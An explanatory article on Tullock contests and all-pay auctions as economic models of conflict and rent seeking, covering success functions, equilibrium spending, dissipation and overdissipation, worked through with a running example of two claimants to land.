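# Tullock contests and all-pay auctions as models of conflict

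## What do the two models describe, and how do they differ?

In economics and game theory, a contest is a game in which rivals compete for a prize by spending resources they cannot recover. Lawsuits, wars, lobbying campaigns and elections are contests in this sense because each side pays for its lawyers, soldiers or advertisements whether or not it wins. Two models dominate the study of contests. In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, spending more raises a rival's chance of winning, but a rival that spends less can still win. In an all-pay auction, the rival that spends the most always wins. The models differ only in this rule, but they predict different levels of spending and different shares of the prize's value used up in the fight.

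Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the example of two claimants fighting over a piece of land. They lose their legal fees if they go to court, or the cost of raising an army if they go to war. Suppose the land is worth 100 to each of them, and one spends 20 and the other 10. The 30 they spend is lost whoever gets the land. An auction is called "all-pay" if the losing bidder must also pay its bid, unlike in an ordinary auction, where it keeps its money.

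### Two rules for choosing the winner

Write n for the number of rivals, x_i for the spending of rival i, and V for the value of the prize. (Where rivals value the prize differently, v1 ≥ v2 ≥ ... replace V.) If rival i wins with probability p_i, its expected payoff is

p_i × V − x_i

In the basic version of both models, all the rivals know the rules and the value of the prize, and they choose their spending at the same time. The formula also assumes risk neutrality, meaning that a rival values a sure 10 as much as a one-in-ten chance of 100.

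What remains is the rule that turns everyone's spending into each rival's probability of winning, which economists call the contest success function. Tullock's version is

p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + ... + x_n^r)

with a chance of 1/n for each rival if nobody spends anything. The exponent r, which some authors write as R, m or γ, measures decisiveness: the higher it is, the more surely the bigger spender wins. At r = 0 spending has no effect. At r = 1 the contest works like a raffle, where a rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and economists call this case the lottery contest.

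In the all-pay auction, p_i is 1 if rival i spends more than everyone else and 0 if anyone spends more than rival i. Papers differ on how to treat ties for the highest outlay. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, give each of the m tied rivals a 1/m chance of the prize. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, have the tied rivals share the prize, but nobody receives it if nobody spends. The choice makes no difference to their basic results because exact ties have probability zero in equilibrium.

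With two rivals, the odds in favour of rival 1 under the Tullock function are (x_1/x_2)^r to 1. A side that spends twice as much as its rival therefore has odds of 2 to 1 at r = 1, 4 to 1 at r = 2 and 8 to 1 at r = 3. The table converts these odds into chances of winning and adds the case of a side that spends only 10% more.

| Rule | Chance of winning with twice the rival's spending | Chance of winning with 10% more spending |
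|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 1/2 | 50% |
| r = 1 (lottery contest) | 2/3 | 52% |
| r = 2 | 4/5 | 55% |
| r = 3 | 8/9 | 57% |
| r = 10 | 1024/1025 | 72% |
| All-pay auction | 1 | 100% |

As r grows without bound, the Tullock contest becomes the all-pay auction. *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking* (Potters, de Vries and van Winden, 1998) therefore treats the auction as the case of infinite r. The odds approach that limit much faster when one side has a large lead in spending than when it has a small one. At r = 3, a side that outspends its rival two to one has about an 89% chance of winning, while a side that spends 10% more has about a 57% chance. A one-cent lead guarantees a win only in the all-pay auction.

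This changes how much each claimant to the land would want to spend. With outlays of 20 and 10 again, the smaller spender in the lottery contest has a one-third chance of winning and an expected payoff of about 23, which it could raise to about 30 by spending 21. In the all-pay auction, the smaller spender loses its 10, but would have made a profit of 79 by spending 21. The bigger spender could also have done better in the auction, since 11 would have won the land just as surely as 20, whereas in the lottery contest spending less would have lowered its chance of winning.

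The Tullock function depends only on the ratio between outlays, so it gives the same chances of winning whether spending is measured in dollars or cents. Corchón points out that the function must therefore jump when all spending falls to zero. If neither claimant spends anything, each has an even chance, but a claimant who spends a single cent against nothing wins for certain, even when r is low.

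The payoff formula does not require a single winner. Corchón notes that p_i can also be the fraction of the prize that rival i receives, so p_i = 2/3 can mean either a two-thirds chance of winning all the land or two thirds of the land for certain. Risk-neutral rivals value the two equally, and the same mathematics covers both, but a claimant who dislikes risk would prefer the division. In Corchón's lobbying example, the share represents the policy itself, which falls between what farmers want and what taxpayers want.

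The all-pay rule is harder to interpret as dividing the prize into shares, because it gives one side everything unless there is a tie. Hillman and Samet apply their model to prizes that go entirely to one side, such as the gains from the location of a government facility. They distinguish these from political compromises, in which a little more influence leads to a slightly better division.

### Equilibrium, dissipation and overdissipation

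Economists predict spending by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no rival can gain by changing only its own. As the calculations above show, outlays of 20 and 10 are not an equilibrium under either rule. A rival using a pure strategy chooses a single level of spending, while one using a mixed strategy draws its spending at random from several levels, with probabilities it sets in advance. The all-pay auction has only mixed equilibria, whereas the Tullock contest has an equilibrium in pure strategies if r is low enough.

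In the all-pay auction, a general or a lobbyist draws a budget at random because a rival could beat a predictable budget by a cent. Hillman and Samet observe that identical rivals who follow the same mixed strategy will still spend different amounts. Unequal spending is therefore poor evidence that the rivals themselves were unequal.

The dissipation rate is expected total spending divided by the value of the prize. At a rate of 0.5, the rivals together spend half of what the prize is worth on average; at a rate of 1, which economists call full dissipation, they spend all of it. Overdissipation means total spending above the value of the prize, either on average or in a single play. Potters and colleagues distinguish the two by reporting both the expected rate and the incidence of overdissipation, meaning how often total spending exceeds the value of the prize.

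Suppose each claimant to the land independently spends 20 or 60 with equal probability (the numbers are made up and are not an equilibrium). Their combined spending is 40 a quarter of the time, 80 half of the time and 120 a quarter of the time. The average is 80, so the dissipation rate is 0.8, but the claimants spend more than the land is worth a quarter of the time.

Baye and colleagues show that total spending can also exceed the prize in equilibrium, though only in particular plays and never on average. A rival can always guarantee a payoff of at least zero by spending nothing, so no rival has a negative expected payoff in equilibrium. The rivals' expected payoffs add up to at most V minus expected total spending. Since that sum cannot be negative, expected spending cannot exceed V. This holds for any success function, provided the rivals calculate correctly and care only about the money.

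A high dissipation rate does not always mean a large social loss. Corchón distinguishes fights over monopoly rights, which a planner concerned with welfare would stop, from contests such as research and development, which the planner might subsidise because the effort produces something useful. Legal fees in the land dispute are closer to spending on fights over monopoly rights.

### From the cost of monopoly to a theory of contests

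Both models grew out of an argument about monopoly. In 1954 the economist Arnold Harberger estimated that monopoly cost the United States about 0.1% of gross national product, counting only the loss from purchases that high prices discourage. In his introduction to Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), Charles Rowley describes Tullock's work on the subject as a reaction against this very small estimate. Tullock argued in 1967 that Harberger had left out what firms spend on becoming monopolists.

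Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, gives the example of a firm that can drive out its competitors by investing $99 and then earn a monopoly profit of $100. The investment is worthwhile, but proper accounts show a profit of only $1, so the monopoly looks harmless. Theft is similar in that the stolen goods only change hands, but thieves' efforts to steal and owners' efforts to stop them use up real resources. Three journals rejected Tullock's original paper before the *Western Economic Journal* accepted it. In 1974 Anne Krueger, who apparently did not know of it, published much the same idea and named the activity rent seeking, where a "rent" is the income from a special privilege.

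Spending on influence is hard to observe, so Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, estimated this missing cost using two assumptions. The first was that firms compete for monopolies until the expected profit from seeking one is zero. The second was that the costs of seeking a monopoly are constant, so that total outlays equal the monopoly's expected value. In his example, ten firms with equal chances pursue a monopoly worth $1 million, and each spends $100,000. The winner gains $900,000 after its own spending, but the ten firms together spend the full $1 million.

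If this is right, an economist can infer the spending from the size of the prize alone. It also changes the estimates greatly. Posner put Harberger's figures into his own formula and got a total cost of about 3.4% of gross national product, though he considered Harberger's way of measuring monopoly prices unsound. He defended the competition assumption as standard in economics, noting that anyone can try to obtain a patent or a television licence.

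Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted 2001) opens with the objection that full dissipation is "not necessarily true", because average cost and marginal cost may differ. Posner's firms stop spending when the last dollar adds one dollar of expected value, but the earlier dollars may each have added more. If they did, the firms make an expected profit and part of the rent survives. The essay introduced the success function now named after Tullock, which can be used to calculate how much survives.

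In some of Tullock's numerical examples, total outlays exceeded the prize. Baye and colleagues quote him as later saying that this result had astonished him, and that the *Journal of Political Economy* rejected the paper because a competitive market could not possibly behave like that. The objection had some merit. Hillman and Samet note that these examples have no equilibrium, and that when Tullock's contest does have one, the rivals generally spend less than the prize is worth.

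That cast doubt on Posner's shortcut, especially for contests with few rivals. Hillman and Samet recount Franklin Fisher's 1985 criticism that full dissipation relies on open competition, whereas often only a few insiders have the connections to compete for a government favour. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, restored full dissipation by adding a stage before the Tullock contest, in which potential rivals randomise over whether to pay a cost of entry. Hillman and Samet restored it by changing the success function so that the biggest spender wins for certain. They showed that equally placed rivals then spend exactly the value of the prize between them on average, whether there are two of them or many. Their result requires risk-neutral rivals and no minimum stake.

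In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, Hillman and Riley (1989) dropped the assumption that all contenders value the prize equally. Contenders who value it less tend to stay out, which is one explanation for why political contests attract few active participants and why spending on lobbying is small relative to the prizes.

By 1989, the argument about how much rivals waste had become largely an argument about the success function. When a few equal rivals compete for a $1 million licence, the all-pay auction implies total spending of $1 million on average, and the lottery contest implies less. It was still unclear whether an equilibrium existed for success functions between these two; Potters and colleagues date the solution for two rivals and finite r above 2 to 1994. Which model fits a court, a ministry or a battlefield depends on whether the bigger spender is certain to win or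 only has better odds. That is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between ministries.

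## How much do rivals spend in a Tullock contest?

In a lottery contest, the two claimants to the land worth 100 will spend 25 each, which together is half the land's value. Each stops at 25 because spending another unit would cost more than the extra chance of winning is worth.

### Equal rivals

Hold the other rivals' spending fixed, and write B for the sum of their terms x_j^r. Rival i's chance of winning is then

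p_i = x_i^r / (x_i^r + B)

Differentiating with respect to x_i gives the rate at which extra spending raises this chance:

r × x_i^(r−1) × B / (x_i^r + B)² = r × p_i × (1 − p_i) / x_i

A rival does best to spend until one more unit adds exactly one unit of expected value, so V times this rate must equal 1. Rearranging gives the first-order condition

x_i = r × p_i × (1 − p_i) × V

which must hold for every rival that spends anything. If n identical rivals all spend the same amount, each has a 1/n chance of winning, so each spends r(n−1)V/n². Together they spend r(n−1)V/n, and the dissipation rate is r(n−1)/n. Subtracting each rival's spending from its expected winnings of V/n leaves a payoff of V(n − r(n−1))/n², as Corchón also finds. The table works this out for a prize of 100 and r = 1.

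| Number of rivals | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |

When two rivals compete for a prize of 100, each spends 25 for an even chance of winning, which is worth 50. Each unit spent therefore returns two on average, but the last unit returns only one. Tullock cited this gap between average and marginal cost in his criticism of Posner. The gap narrows as more rivals join, because each rival spends less but total spending rises.

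Total spending can also understate what the contest costs. Corchón lets people choose between entering the contest and doing productive work at a fixed return. If that return is 4 and the prize is 100, five people enter the lottery contest, because with five entrants each one's expected payoff is also 4. They spend a total of 80 on the contest and give up 20 in earnings, so the full cost equals the prize, as Posner assumed.

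With r below 1, the formula implies that total spending never approaches the value of the prize, however many rivals there are. At r = 0.5 it levels off at 50. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, are sceptical of this prediction. When r is below 1, x_i^r rises at an infinite rate at zero spending, and this matters most in a crowded contest, where everyone spends close to zero. They replace x_i^r with (x_i + k)^r − k^r, which makes the rate finite for any positive k, and total spending then approaches the full prize as the number of identical rivals grows. The ceiling of 50 therefore depends on the infinite rate at zero, a feature of the function that nobody chose for its realism.

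### When a rival would rather spend nothing

The first-order condition finds a level of spending at which small changes do not help, but a rival can also stay out altogether. Putting the condition into the payoff formula gives

expected payoff = p_i × V × (1 − r(1 − p_i))

A rival competes in a pure equilibrium only if its chance of winning, p_i, is at least 1 − 1/r, because otherwise its expected payoff would be negative. The minimum is one-third at r = 1.5 and one-half at r = 2. Equal rivals have a 1/n chance each, so they can all compete in a pure equilibrium only if r ≤ n/(n−1). The limit is 2 for two rivals, 1.5 for three and 1.25 for five.

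With three rivals and r = 2, the formula implies that each spends 44.4 for a one-third chance of winning 100, an expected loss of 11.1. Any one of them would do better to spend nothing, so this is not an equilibrium. Their total spending would be 133. The formula's dissipation rate, r(n−1)/n, exceeds 1 exactly when r exceeds n/(n−1), which explains how Tullock could calculate totals above the value of the prize.

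Cornes and Hartley show that when r is above 1, a rival's payoff first falls as its spending rises from zero, because a small outlay buys almost no chance of winning. The payoff then has at most one peak, so the rival's best choice is either to spend the amount at that peak or to spend nothing. Comparing the payoff at the peak with zero is enough to determine which is better.

With three or more rivals, there can still be a pure equilibrium in which some of them stay out. *A General Analysis of Rent-Seeking Games* (Perez-Castrillo and Verdier, 1992) characterised all the pure equilibria for identical rivals, and Cornes and Hartley later extended its results. If m rivals compete, each spends r(m−1)V/m², as if the others did not exist. Each competitor's chance of winning, 1/m, must be at least 1 − 1/r, so m can be at most r/(r−1). Those who stay out must also have no reason to enter, which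 sets a lower limit on m.

Three rivals at r = 1.5 have four pure equilibria. In one, all three spend 33.3 each, which uses up the whole prize of 100 and leaves them with nothing on average. In the others, two rivals spend 37.5 each, or 75 in total, and each expects a payoff of 12.5, while the third stays out. If the third entered against them, even its best positive outlay, around 25, would lose it between 3 and 4 on average. Each rival would like to be one of the active pair, but the model does not determine which equilibrium will occur. Cornes and Hartley acknowledge that predictions in this range depend on strong assumptions about the rivals' ability to coordinate.

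A small rise in r can also reduce spending. At r = 1.5, three active rivals spend 100 in total, but at r = 1.6 only two of the three can be active, and they spend 80. Above r = 2, even two equal rivals cannot both have the required chance of winning, and a lone active rival would cut its spending to almost nothing. Equal rivals then have no pure equilibrium and must randomise.

### Two unequal rivals

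Suppose one claimant values the land at v1 and the other at a lower v2. The first-order condition still applies, with each rival's own value in place of V. Since 1 − p1 = p2, it becomes

x_i = r × p1 × p2 × v_i

for both rivals. They therefore spend in proportion to their values: a claimant who values the land twice as highly spends twice as much. Putting this ratio into the Tullock function gives p1 = v1^r / (v1^r + v2^r).

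With values of 100 and 50 and r = 1, the stronger claimant has a two-thirds chance of winning. It spends 22.2 and the weaker one spends 11.1. Both would spend 25 if the weaker claimant's value rose to 100. If the stronger claimant's value rose to 200 instead, it would spend 32, but the weaker one would cut its spending to 8. A more eager opponent can therefore provoke a rival or discourage it, depending on which of them started ahead. (How these totals compare with spending in an all-pay auction is a separate matter.)

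The stronger claimant may prefer the contest to a free coin toss for the land. Corchón calculates that this happens in the lottery contest when v1 is more than about 2.4 times v2. If the claimants value the land at 100 and 50, the stronger one prefers the coin toss, because its expected value is 50 from the toss and 44.4 from the contest. If the values are 100 and 40, it prefers the contest.

Inequality makes a pure equilibrium harder to sustain. The weaker rival must have a chance of at least 1 − 1/r, which means that p1 can be at most 1/r. Substituting the formula for p1 gives the existence condition

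r ≤ 1 + (v2/v1)^r

For equal rivals, the limit on r is 2. It falls to about 1.38 when one rival values the prize twice as highly as the other, and to about 1.08 when the difference is tenfold. At r = 1.5 with values of 100 and 50, the weaker rival would spend about 14.5 under the formula for a chance of winning worth only 13.1. It would do better to stay out, but the stronger rival would then spend almost nothing, giving the weaker one a reason to enter again. This problem doesn't arise in the lottery contest, because the condition always holds at r = 1.

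Rivals may also differ in r itself, for example if one side's spending has increasing returns and the other's does not. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difficulty of determining whether a pure equilibrium exists depends on how many rivals have an r above 1 and up to 2. If there are only a few, a computer can determine this quickly. As their number grows, the problem becomes NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case. One source of difficulty is that each of these rivals may compete or stay out, so every extra one doubles the number of combinations to consider. Computing approximate equilibria remains feasible.

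### Who competes in a lottery with many rivals

At r = 1 there is an explicit solution for any number of unequal rivals. Write X for total spending. In a lottery contest x_i = p_i × X, and putting this into the first-order condition gives

p_i = 1 − X/v_i

for every active rival. The chances of the m active rivals must add up to 1, so

X = (m − 1) / (1/v1 + 1/v2 + ... + 1/vm)

and each of them spends x_i = X(1 − X/v_i). A rival whose value is no higher than X stays out. Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, state the solution in this form and use it in advising online workers which contests to enter.

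The two rivals with the highest values are always active. Others join in descending order of value until the next one's value is no higher than X, the total that those already included would spend. If four rivals value the prize at 100, 80, 60 and 50, the first two alone would spend 44.4 in total. The third values the prize at more than that, so it joins, and total spending rises to 51.1. The fourth stays out, although it would have competed without the third. The three active rivals spend about 25, 18.5 and 7.6, and their chances of winning are 49%, 36% and 15%.

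With three rivals, the weakest stays out if 1/v3 is at least 1/v1 + 1/v2. Two claimants who value the land at 100 therefore deter any third who values it at 50 or less. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, also let unit costs differ between rivals, in which case v_i divided by rival i's unit cost replaces v_i. In their model, a coordinator chooses how valuable the prize appears to its subordinates, and can use this choice to drive a weak enough opponent out of the contest.

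Large numbers of strong rivals have the same effect. Five rivals who each value the prize at 100 spend 80 in total, so nobody who values it at 80 or less joins in. A lottery contest with many unequal rivals therefore comes to resemble one between equals, with total spending close to the highest value. With few rivals, inequality lowers spending. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, consider two rivals who value the prize equally but differ in how much a unit of spending achieves. Together they spend half the prize if equally effective, 44% if one is twice as effective as the other, and about 17% if one is ten times as effective.

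### Is there only one equilibrium?

For r up to 1, the contest has no other equilibria, which makes these predictions more useful. Szidarovszky and Okuguchi proved in 1997 that the pure equilibrium is unique, even if the rivals differ, and Cornes and Hartley later found a simpler proof.

The usual method is to study each rival's best reply to the others' spending. In a lottery contest for 100, the best reply rises until the others spend 25 in total and then falls, so standard theorems that require replies to move in one direction don't apply. Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion*, instead work out each rival's chance of winning at each level of total spending X, which they call the rival's share function. In the lottery contest, this is the formula above, p_i = 1 − X/v_i, with a minimum of zero. As X rises, the sum of the shares falls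 from above 1 to zero, so it equals 1 at exactly one value of X. That value determines how much each rival spends.

For r below 1, the same argument works with the sum of the x_j^r terms in place of total spending. For r above 1, it fails because a rival's share falls to 1 − 1/r and then drops straight to zero. The sum of the shares can therefore jump past 1, leaving no pure equilibrium, or equal 1 in more than one way, as with the three rivals at r = 1.5.

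Ghosh (2023) notes in *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* that mixed strategies add no equilibria when r is at most 1. Ewerhart (2017) proves in *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests* that a contest between two unequal rivals has only one equilibrium for any r up to 2. Where the existence condition fails within that range, this equilibrium must be in mixed strategies. *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information* extends Szidarovszky and Okuguchi's conditions to rivals with private information.

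### Collusion and learning by trial

In a Nash equilibrium, rivals choose their spending independently. The two claimants to the land would both gain by agreeing to spend less. If they hired the same agent, who spent 5 on behalf of each, each would still have an even chance of winning, and each one's expected payoff would rise from 25 to 45. But a claimant who dismissed the agent and spent 25 against the other's 5 would win five times out of six, for an expected payoff of 58.3.

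Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, prove that if a two-player contest has a strict pure equilibrium, it has no other coarse correlated equilibrium. In a strict pure equilibrium, each rival spends a fixed amount and would lose by changing it at all. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a scheme for the rivals' spending, possibly coordinated and randomised, in which neither can gain by opting out in advance and committing to a fixed outlay while the other's spending stays as planned. Every Nash equilibrium meets this definition, but many games have other coarse correlated equilibria as well. In these contests, any other scheme fails because at least one rival would gain by opting out.

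The proof relies on the two chances of winning adding up to 1. Each rival's payoff is measured as a fraction of its own value for the prize. Suppose the rivals choose any pair of outlays other than the equilibrium pair. The total they would gain if each switched alone to its equilibrium outlay equals the total they would lose if each switched alone from equilibrium to its outlay in that pair. In the land example, each claimant gains 13.3 by raising its spending from 5 to 25 while the other stays at 5, and would lose 13.3 by cutting it from 25 to 5 while the other stays at 25. Because the equilibrium is strict, the total loss is positive, so at least one rival always gains by switching to its equilibrium outlay.

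For equal rivals, this covers every r below 2. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg include r = 2, but the equilibrium there is not strict, because each rival spends 50 for an even chance of 100 and would do equally well by spending nothing. For unequal rivals, r must be below the existence limit derived above. The theorem also assumes that nobody punishes a rival for abandoning the agreement. If one rival could credibly threaten to spend 100 whenever the other abandoned it, the low spending could last.

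The result also applies to rivals who learn by trial and error instead of calculating an equilibrium. Suppose two firms compete repeatedly. A firm's regret is the gap between what it would have earned by always spending the best fixed amount and what it did earn. Many simple learning rules reduce average regret towards zero over time. If both firms follow such rules, the pattern of their spending approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which here contains a single point. Two equal firms competing for a prize of 100 at r = 1 will therefore end up spending close to 25 each in almost every round. Neither needs to know how the other values the prize, and they will not drift into tacit collusion. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and it does not apply to people who stop adjusting while they still have regret.

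A cruder way to learn is to make the best reply to whatever the other side spent last time. If one claimant starts at 10 in the lottery contest, the other replies with 21.6, the first then moves to 24.9, and the next reply is almost exactly 25. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Elkind and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for any number of rivals and r up to 1, continuous adjustment towards best replies always converges to the equilibrium, though it may never reach it exactly. Three rivals at r = 1.5 have four pure equilibria. Each is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so low regret alone does not determine whether the rivals end up spending 75 or 100 in total.

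## How much do rivals spend in an all-pay auction?

In an all-pay auction, two claimants to land worth 100 spend 100 between them on average, so the fight leaves them with nothing.

### Why no fixed outlays can last

Suppose each claimant chooses a fixed amount to spend. Unequal amounts, such as the 20 and 10 considered earlier, cannot last because the bigger spender could win with less. If both spend the same amount below 100, each has an even chance of winning but could win for certain by adding a cent. If both spend the same amount and it is 100 or more, each expects to lose at least 50 and would rather stay out. These cases cover every pair of amounts, and *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) uses this elimination to show that the auction has no pure equilibrium.

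Hillman and Samet extend the argument to any number of rivals. Anyone who spends something, but less than the highest spender, loses that money, so in a pure equilibrium everyone who spends anything would have to spend the same amount. A lone spender could then spend less and still win, and one of several tied spenders could add a cent and win outright.

In the lottery contest, claimants who keep choosing the best response to each other's last outlay end up spending 25 each. In the auction, they keep outbidding each other by a cent until outlays get close to 100, when another raise is no longer worth it. One claimant then drops to zero, the other cuts its spending to a cent, and outlays start rising again.

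### Two equal rivals

A rival will choose its spending at random only if every amount it might choose gives it the same expected payoff and no other amount gives it more. Otherwise it would switch to a better amount. This indifference condition is enough to work out the equilibrium.

Write F2(x) for the probability that rival 2 spends x or less. If exact ties have probability zero, rival 1 wins with probability F2(x) when it spends x, and its expected payoff is

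F2(x) × V − x

This must equal some constant for every x that rival 1 might draw. The two ends of the range of outlays determine the constant.

Start at the top. Both rivals must have the same highest outlay, because a rival with a higher one could reduce it and still be certain to win. Call this outlay t. A rival that spends t wins for certain, so its payoff is V − t. At the bottom of the range, the rivals cannot both have an atom at zero (that is, both spend exactly nothing with positive probability), since either would gain by adding a cent. At least one of them therefore has almost no chance of winning with its smallest outlays, and its expected payoff must be zero. For equal rivals this means that V − t = 0, so both draw from a range that ends at V and both expect to earn nothing. The indifference condition becomes F2(x) × V − x = 0, and the same holds with the rivals exchanged. Hence

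F1(x) = F2(x) = x/V

In equilibrium, each rival is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and V. Neither rival chooses any single amount above zero with positive probability. If one rival spent exactly 40 in a tenth of all plays, the other would never spend just under 40, because spending a cent more than 40 would win much more often. The first rival could then spend slightly less than 40 without losing any more often. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) prove in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that two equal rivals have no other equilibrium.

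A claimant who spends 30 on the land wins 30% of the time, and one who spends 80 wins 80% of the time. Each extra unit of spending raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth exactly one unit. Claimants therefore expect no net gain, and on average their combined spending equals the full value of the land, unlike in the lottery contest.

Each claimant spends 50 on average. The winner usually spends more than the loser, with averages of about 67 for the winner and 33 for the loser, so on average the winner gains 33 and the loser loses 33. Total spending ranges from 0 to 200. Its distribution is symmetric around 100, the value of the land, so it exceeds that value in half of all plays. It exceeds 150 in one play out of eight. Even then the winner gains, since neither claimant ever spends more than 100.

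### A larger number of equal rivals

With n equal rivals, a rival that spends x must beat all n − 1 others. If they all use the same strategy, the indifference condition is F(x)^(n−1) × V − x = 0, which gives

F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1))

Hillman and Samet calculate that each rival then spends V/n on average, so total spending averages V for any n. When there are many rivals, most spend very little. If 11 rivals compete for a prize of $100, each spends less than 10 cents half of the time, but averages about $9 because it occasionally spends a great deal. Someone who observed only a few of these rivals could easily underestimate total spending.

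Baye and colleagues show that the probability of overdissipation, where rivals together spend more than the prize is worth, falls from 50% with two rivals towards 44% as the number of rivals grows without limit. With three rivals, it is 1 − π/6, or about 48%.

Full dissipation on average depends more on the model's assumptions. Suppose the contest requires a minimum outlay of 20 for a prize of 100, and nobody receives the prize if nobody spends. With two rivals, each stays out a fifth of the time, and expected total spending is 96. The prize goes unclaimed in 4% of plays, so its expected value is also 96, and Hillman and Samet regard dissipation as complete in this sense. As the number of rivals grows, total spending falls towards 80. Risk-averse rivals choose small outlays more often and spend less than V in total, however many there are.

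### Two unequal rivals

Now let the stronger rival value the prize at v1 and the weaker one at v2. Rival 2 will never spend more than v2, so rival 1 can be sure of a payoff of practically v1 − v2 by spending a cent more than that. Since at least one rival must have a payoff of zero, it has to be rival 2. The highest outlay t is therefore v2, and rival 1's payoff is exactly v1 − v2. The two indifference conditions are

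F2(x) × v1 − x = v1 − v2

F1(x) × v2 − x = 0

and solving them gives, for x between 0 and v2,

F1(x) = x/v2

F2(x) = (v1 − v2 + x)/v1

Setting x to zero in the second formula shows that the weaker rival spends nothing with probability (v1 − v2)/v1. Otherwise it draws its spending from the same uniform distribution as the stronger rival and wins half the time. Its overall chance of winning is therefore v2/(2v1). On average, the stronger rival spends v2/2 and the weaker one spends v2²/(2v1).

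If the claimants value the land at 100 and 50, the stronger one is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 50, and it spends 25 on average. The weaker one stays out half of the time, spends 12.5 on average and wins a quarter of the time. The stronger claimant's winnings are worth 75 on average, which leaves it with 50 after its spending. The weaker one's winnings are worth 12.5 on average, the same as its average spending.

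Each rival's strategy has to make the other rival indifferent, so it depends partly on the other's value. If the stronger claimant's value rises from 100 to 200, its own spending does not change, but the weaker claimant now stays out three-quarters of the time and its average spending falls to 6.25. In the lottery contest, the stronger claimant would raise its spending from 22.2 to 32.

Baye and colleagues point out that a difference in values can also represent a difference in ability. Suppose both claimants value the land at 100, but one must pay 2 for each unit of effort and the other only 1. The less able claimant chooses its effort as if it valued the land at 50 and paid 1 per unit. It makes half as much effort as its rival on average but pays twice as much per unit, so each spends 25 on average. The more able claimant still wins three times out of four, so equal spending does not show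 that rivals are equally matched.

### When a third rival could join

If v1, v2 and v3 are all different, the rival with the lowest value spends nothing. If it spent x, it would beat rival 1 with probability x/v2. Even if rival 2 never spent anything, the third rival's expected winnings would be only x × v3/v2, less than the x it spent. This holds however close the values are, so a third rival with a value of 79 spends nothing against rivals with values of 100 and 80. In the lottery contest, a third rival with a value of only 60 would spend something against the same two.

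The outcome is much less definite when rivals are exactly equal. With three or more equal rivals, Baye and colleagues found a continuum of equilibria between the symmetric one and those in which some rivals drop out completely. Hillman and Samet had believed that only those two kinds existed. With three rivals and a prize worth 1, for example, there is an equilibrium for every number b between 0 and 1. Two rivals draw their spending at random from the whole range between 0 and 1. The third spends nothing with probability √b, and otherwise draws an amount above b.

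When b = 1/4, the third rival spends nothing half of the time and otherwise spends at least 1/4. Between 0 and 1/4, the other two use F(x) = 2x. Above 1/4, all three use F(x) = √x. If one of the first two rivals spends x below 1/4, it beats the other with probability 2x and the third with probability 1/2, so it wins with probability x and breaks even. If the third rival spent x in this range, it would have to beat both of the others, and its chance of winning would be only 4x². At x = 1/8, that chance is 1/16, so on average it would win back only half of what it spent. Above 1/4, each rival beats both opponents with probability √x × √x = x, so all three break even.

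In this equilibrium the first two rivals spend about 0.354 each on average and the third about 0.292, which adds up to 1. The average total must be 1 for every b, because one rival always wins the prize, which is worth 1, and all three have an expected payoff of zero. Which equilibrium they play affects only how the spending and the chances of winning are divided among them, and how often total spending exceeds the prize. When b = 1 and the third rival always spends nothing, this happens in 50% of plays, compared with 48% in the symmetric equilibrium.

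Total spending does vary across equilibria when one strong rival faces several equal weaker ones. Baye and colleagues give an example in which the rivals value the prize at 2, 1 and 1. The table shows the two extremes of the continuum of equilibria for this example, with the values multiplied by 50 to give 100, 50 and 50.

| | Only one weak rival ever spends | Both weak rivals use the same strategy |
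|---|---|---|
| Strong rival's average spending | 25 | 22.4 |
| Weak rivals' average spending together | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| Average total spending | 37.5 | 36.2 |
| Strong rival's chance of winning | 75% | 72.4% |

A second active challenger lowers total spending here. The strong rival's payoff is 50 in every equilibrium and each weak rival's is zero, so total spending equals the average value of the prize to whoever wins it, minus 50. That average is highest when the strong rival wins most often, which happens when it has only one active opponent.

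Baye and colleagues apply the result to lobbying over a monopoly. Several firms lobby for the monopoly profit, and a consumer group lobbies the regulator to hold the price to marginal cost. If the consumers win, they gain an amount equal to that profit plus Harberger's loss from discouraged purchases. If there are two firms and the profit and the loss are each 50, the values are again 100 for the consumers and 50 for each firm.

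When lobbying is pure waste, the expected social cost is 50 in every equilibrium, because the extra lobbying with one active firm exactly offsets the lower risk of a monopoly. If the spending instead consists of bribes, which are only transfers, the only loss comes from the purchases that a monopoly discourages. That expected loss is 12.5 with one active firm and 13.8 with two. A corrupt regulator also does slightly better with one active firm, collecting 37.5 instead of 36.2. These differences are small, but the model does not predict which equilibrium will occur.

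### A formula for payoffs without the strategies

The payoffs are easier to predict than the strategies. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2009) derives the payoffs for a much larger class of contests, in which there may be several identical prizes and rivals may differ in their costs, head starts and attitudes to risk. Each rival chooses a score, such as a level of influence over an official, and the highest scores win.

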